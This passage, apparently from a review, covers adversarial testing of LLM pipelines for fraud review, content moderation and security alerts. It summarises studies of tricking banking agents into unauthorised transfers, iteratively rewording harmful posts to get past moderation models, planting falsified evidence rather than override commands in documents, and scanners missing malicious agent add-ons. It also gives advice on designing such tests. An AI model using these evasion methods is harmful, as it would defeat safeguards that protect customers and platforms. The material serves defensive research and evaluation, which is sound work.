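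The other costs are small. Gemini 4 cost about $2 for two simulated days, and sending high-risk alerts straight to analysts reduced calls by 19%. As a company grows, reviewers' attention becomes the constraint. One of the better pipelines found 62% of attacks within the limit of ten false positives, but 32% with ten times the people and traffic.

### Measurements in fraud and content moderation

Fraud research has no equivalent of this study. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported the time or the dollar cost per decision, or whether the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Gabani also found no test that combined several kinds of attack on a whole fraud review process.

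*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent with a policy layer into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. But the restrictive policy gave the agent no permitted actions and a transfer limit of $0, which prevents transfers just as switching the agent off would. The contest had no honest customers, so it shows that the rules held but not how they would affect legitimate use. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the control.

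*NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed rules that check each action an agent attempts. The rules refused all 183 harmful actions that agents attempted under attack, and each check took about 3 microseconds. When a locally run language model did the checking instead, the share of tasks that agents completed in all five repeated trials was 16 percentage points lower.

A second benchmark called *FraudBench*, unrelated to the loan experiments described earlier, tests models that have to enforce the policy themselves. Pai and Xian (2026) gave four agents tools for tasks such as resetting PINs and moving money, and had another language model play fraudulent callers in 107 scenarios. The agents resisted between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks. None resisted more than two of the nine involving money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts. The best agent's result fell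 from 64.5% to 51.0% when it had to find the relevant policy documents itself. Each figure comes from a single trial per scenario.

In content moderation, the adaptive attacker is an ordinary user who rewords a blocked post. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,002 harmful Chinese posts that had got past real platforms' moderation. Seven leading models missed 38.4% of them as written and 80.3% after 12 rounds of rewriting. The first figure is high partly because the posts had already got past one moderation system. Rewrites developed against one model also got past another in about half of cases, so an attacker could practise on a different model from the one they want to get past. Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so a model that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

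### How to test a pipeline

A test should follow each harmful case from the evidence to the final action, because a correct analysis can still lead to a wrong decision. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined tools that scan downloadable add-ons for AI agents. In the modes that use language models, the tools had produced a finding for 64.3% to 90.4% of the attacks they missed, but then rated it too low or dismissed it on review. A test that checked only whether the model noticed the attack would have counted these cases as successes.

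To measure the effect of injected text, testers need pairs of inputs that differ only in that text. Otherwise they will blame the text for mistakes the model makes anyway. Without any injected text, Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks, and an unpaired test could have reported all 19 as successful injections. Gemini 4 also changed some verdicts when given the same alert twice, so each pair needs several runs.

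The test text has to include false evidence as well as commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted text in documents that language models used to write compliance records. Commands to override the model's instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, so it would have passed a test that contained only such commands. But falsified content was the most successful kind of attack on every task.

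An adaptive attacker should get the same feedback as a real one, and the report should state how many tries it had. The choice of attacker matters just as much. When Jian and colleagues replaced a DeepSeek model with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the success rate against the same moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 73.0% to 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, wrote harmless versions or returned warnings. Pai and Xian avoided heavily safety-trained models as callers for this reason. Testers should record an attacker's refusal as a failed test, not a successful defence.

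Testers should also withhold some attack types from everyone who tunes the system, including the people who write its rules. Canale's gap between 88% and 17% came mostly from tuned rules, so testers would have missed it if they had withheld examples only from the language model.

The analyst model has to be live, since the simulated analyst in the Watchtower experiment greatly overestimated the effect of direct commands. It should also work in a realistic environment. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), agents investigate alerts as an analyst would, by searching a working log system loaded with recorded attacks. An agent that has to choose its own searches can miss evidence that a prepared prompt would have given it.

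Testers should count a refusal or a malformed answer from the analyst model as a failed analysis, and record whether the pipeline then released or held the case. Canale's local models returned no valid verdict on about 2% of alerts in one test.

Pai and Xian propose using an agent that refuses every request as a baseline, and matching each fraudulent caller with an honest customer who makes a similar request. Their first results include no honest customers. An agent that always refuses would stop every unauthorised transfer but complete none of the honest ones, so a pipeline has to be judged on both how many unauthorised transfers it stops and how many honest ones it completes.
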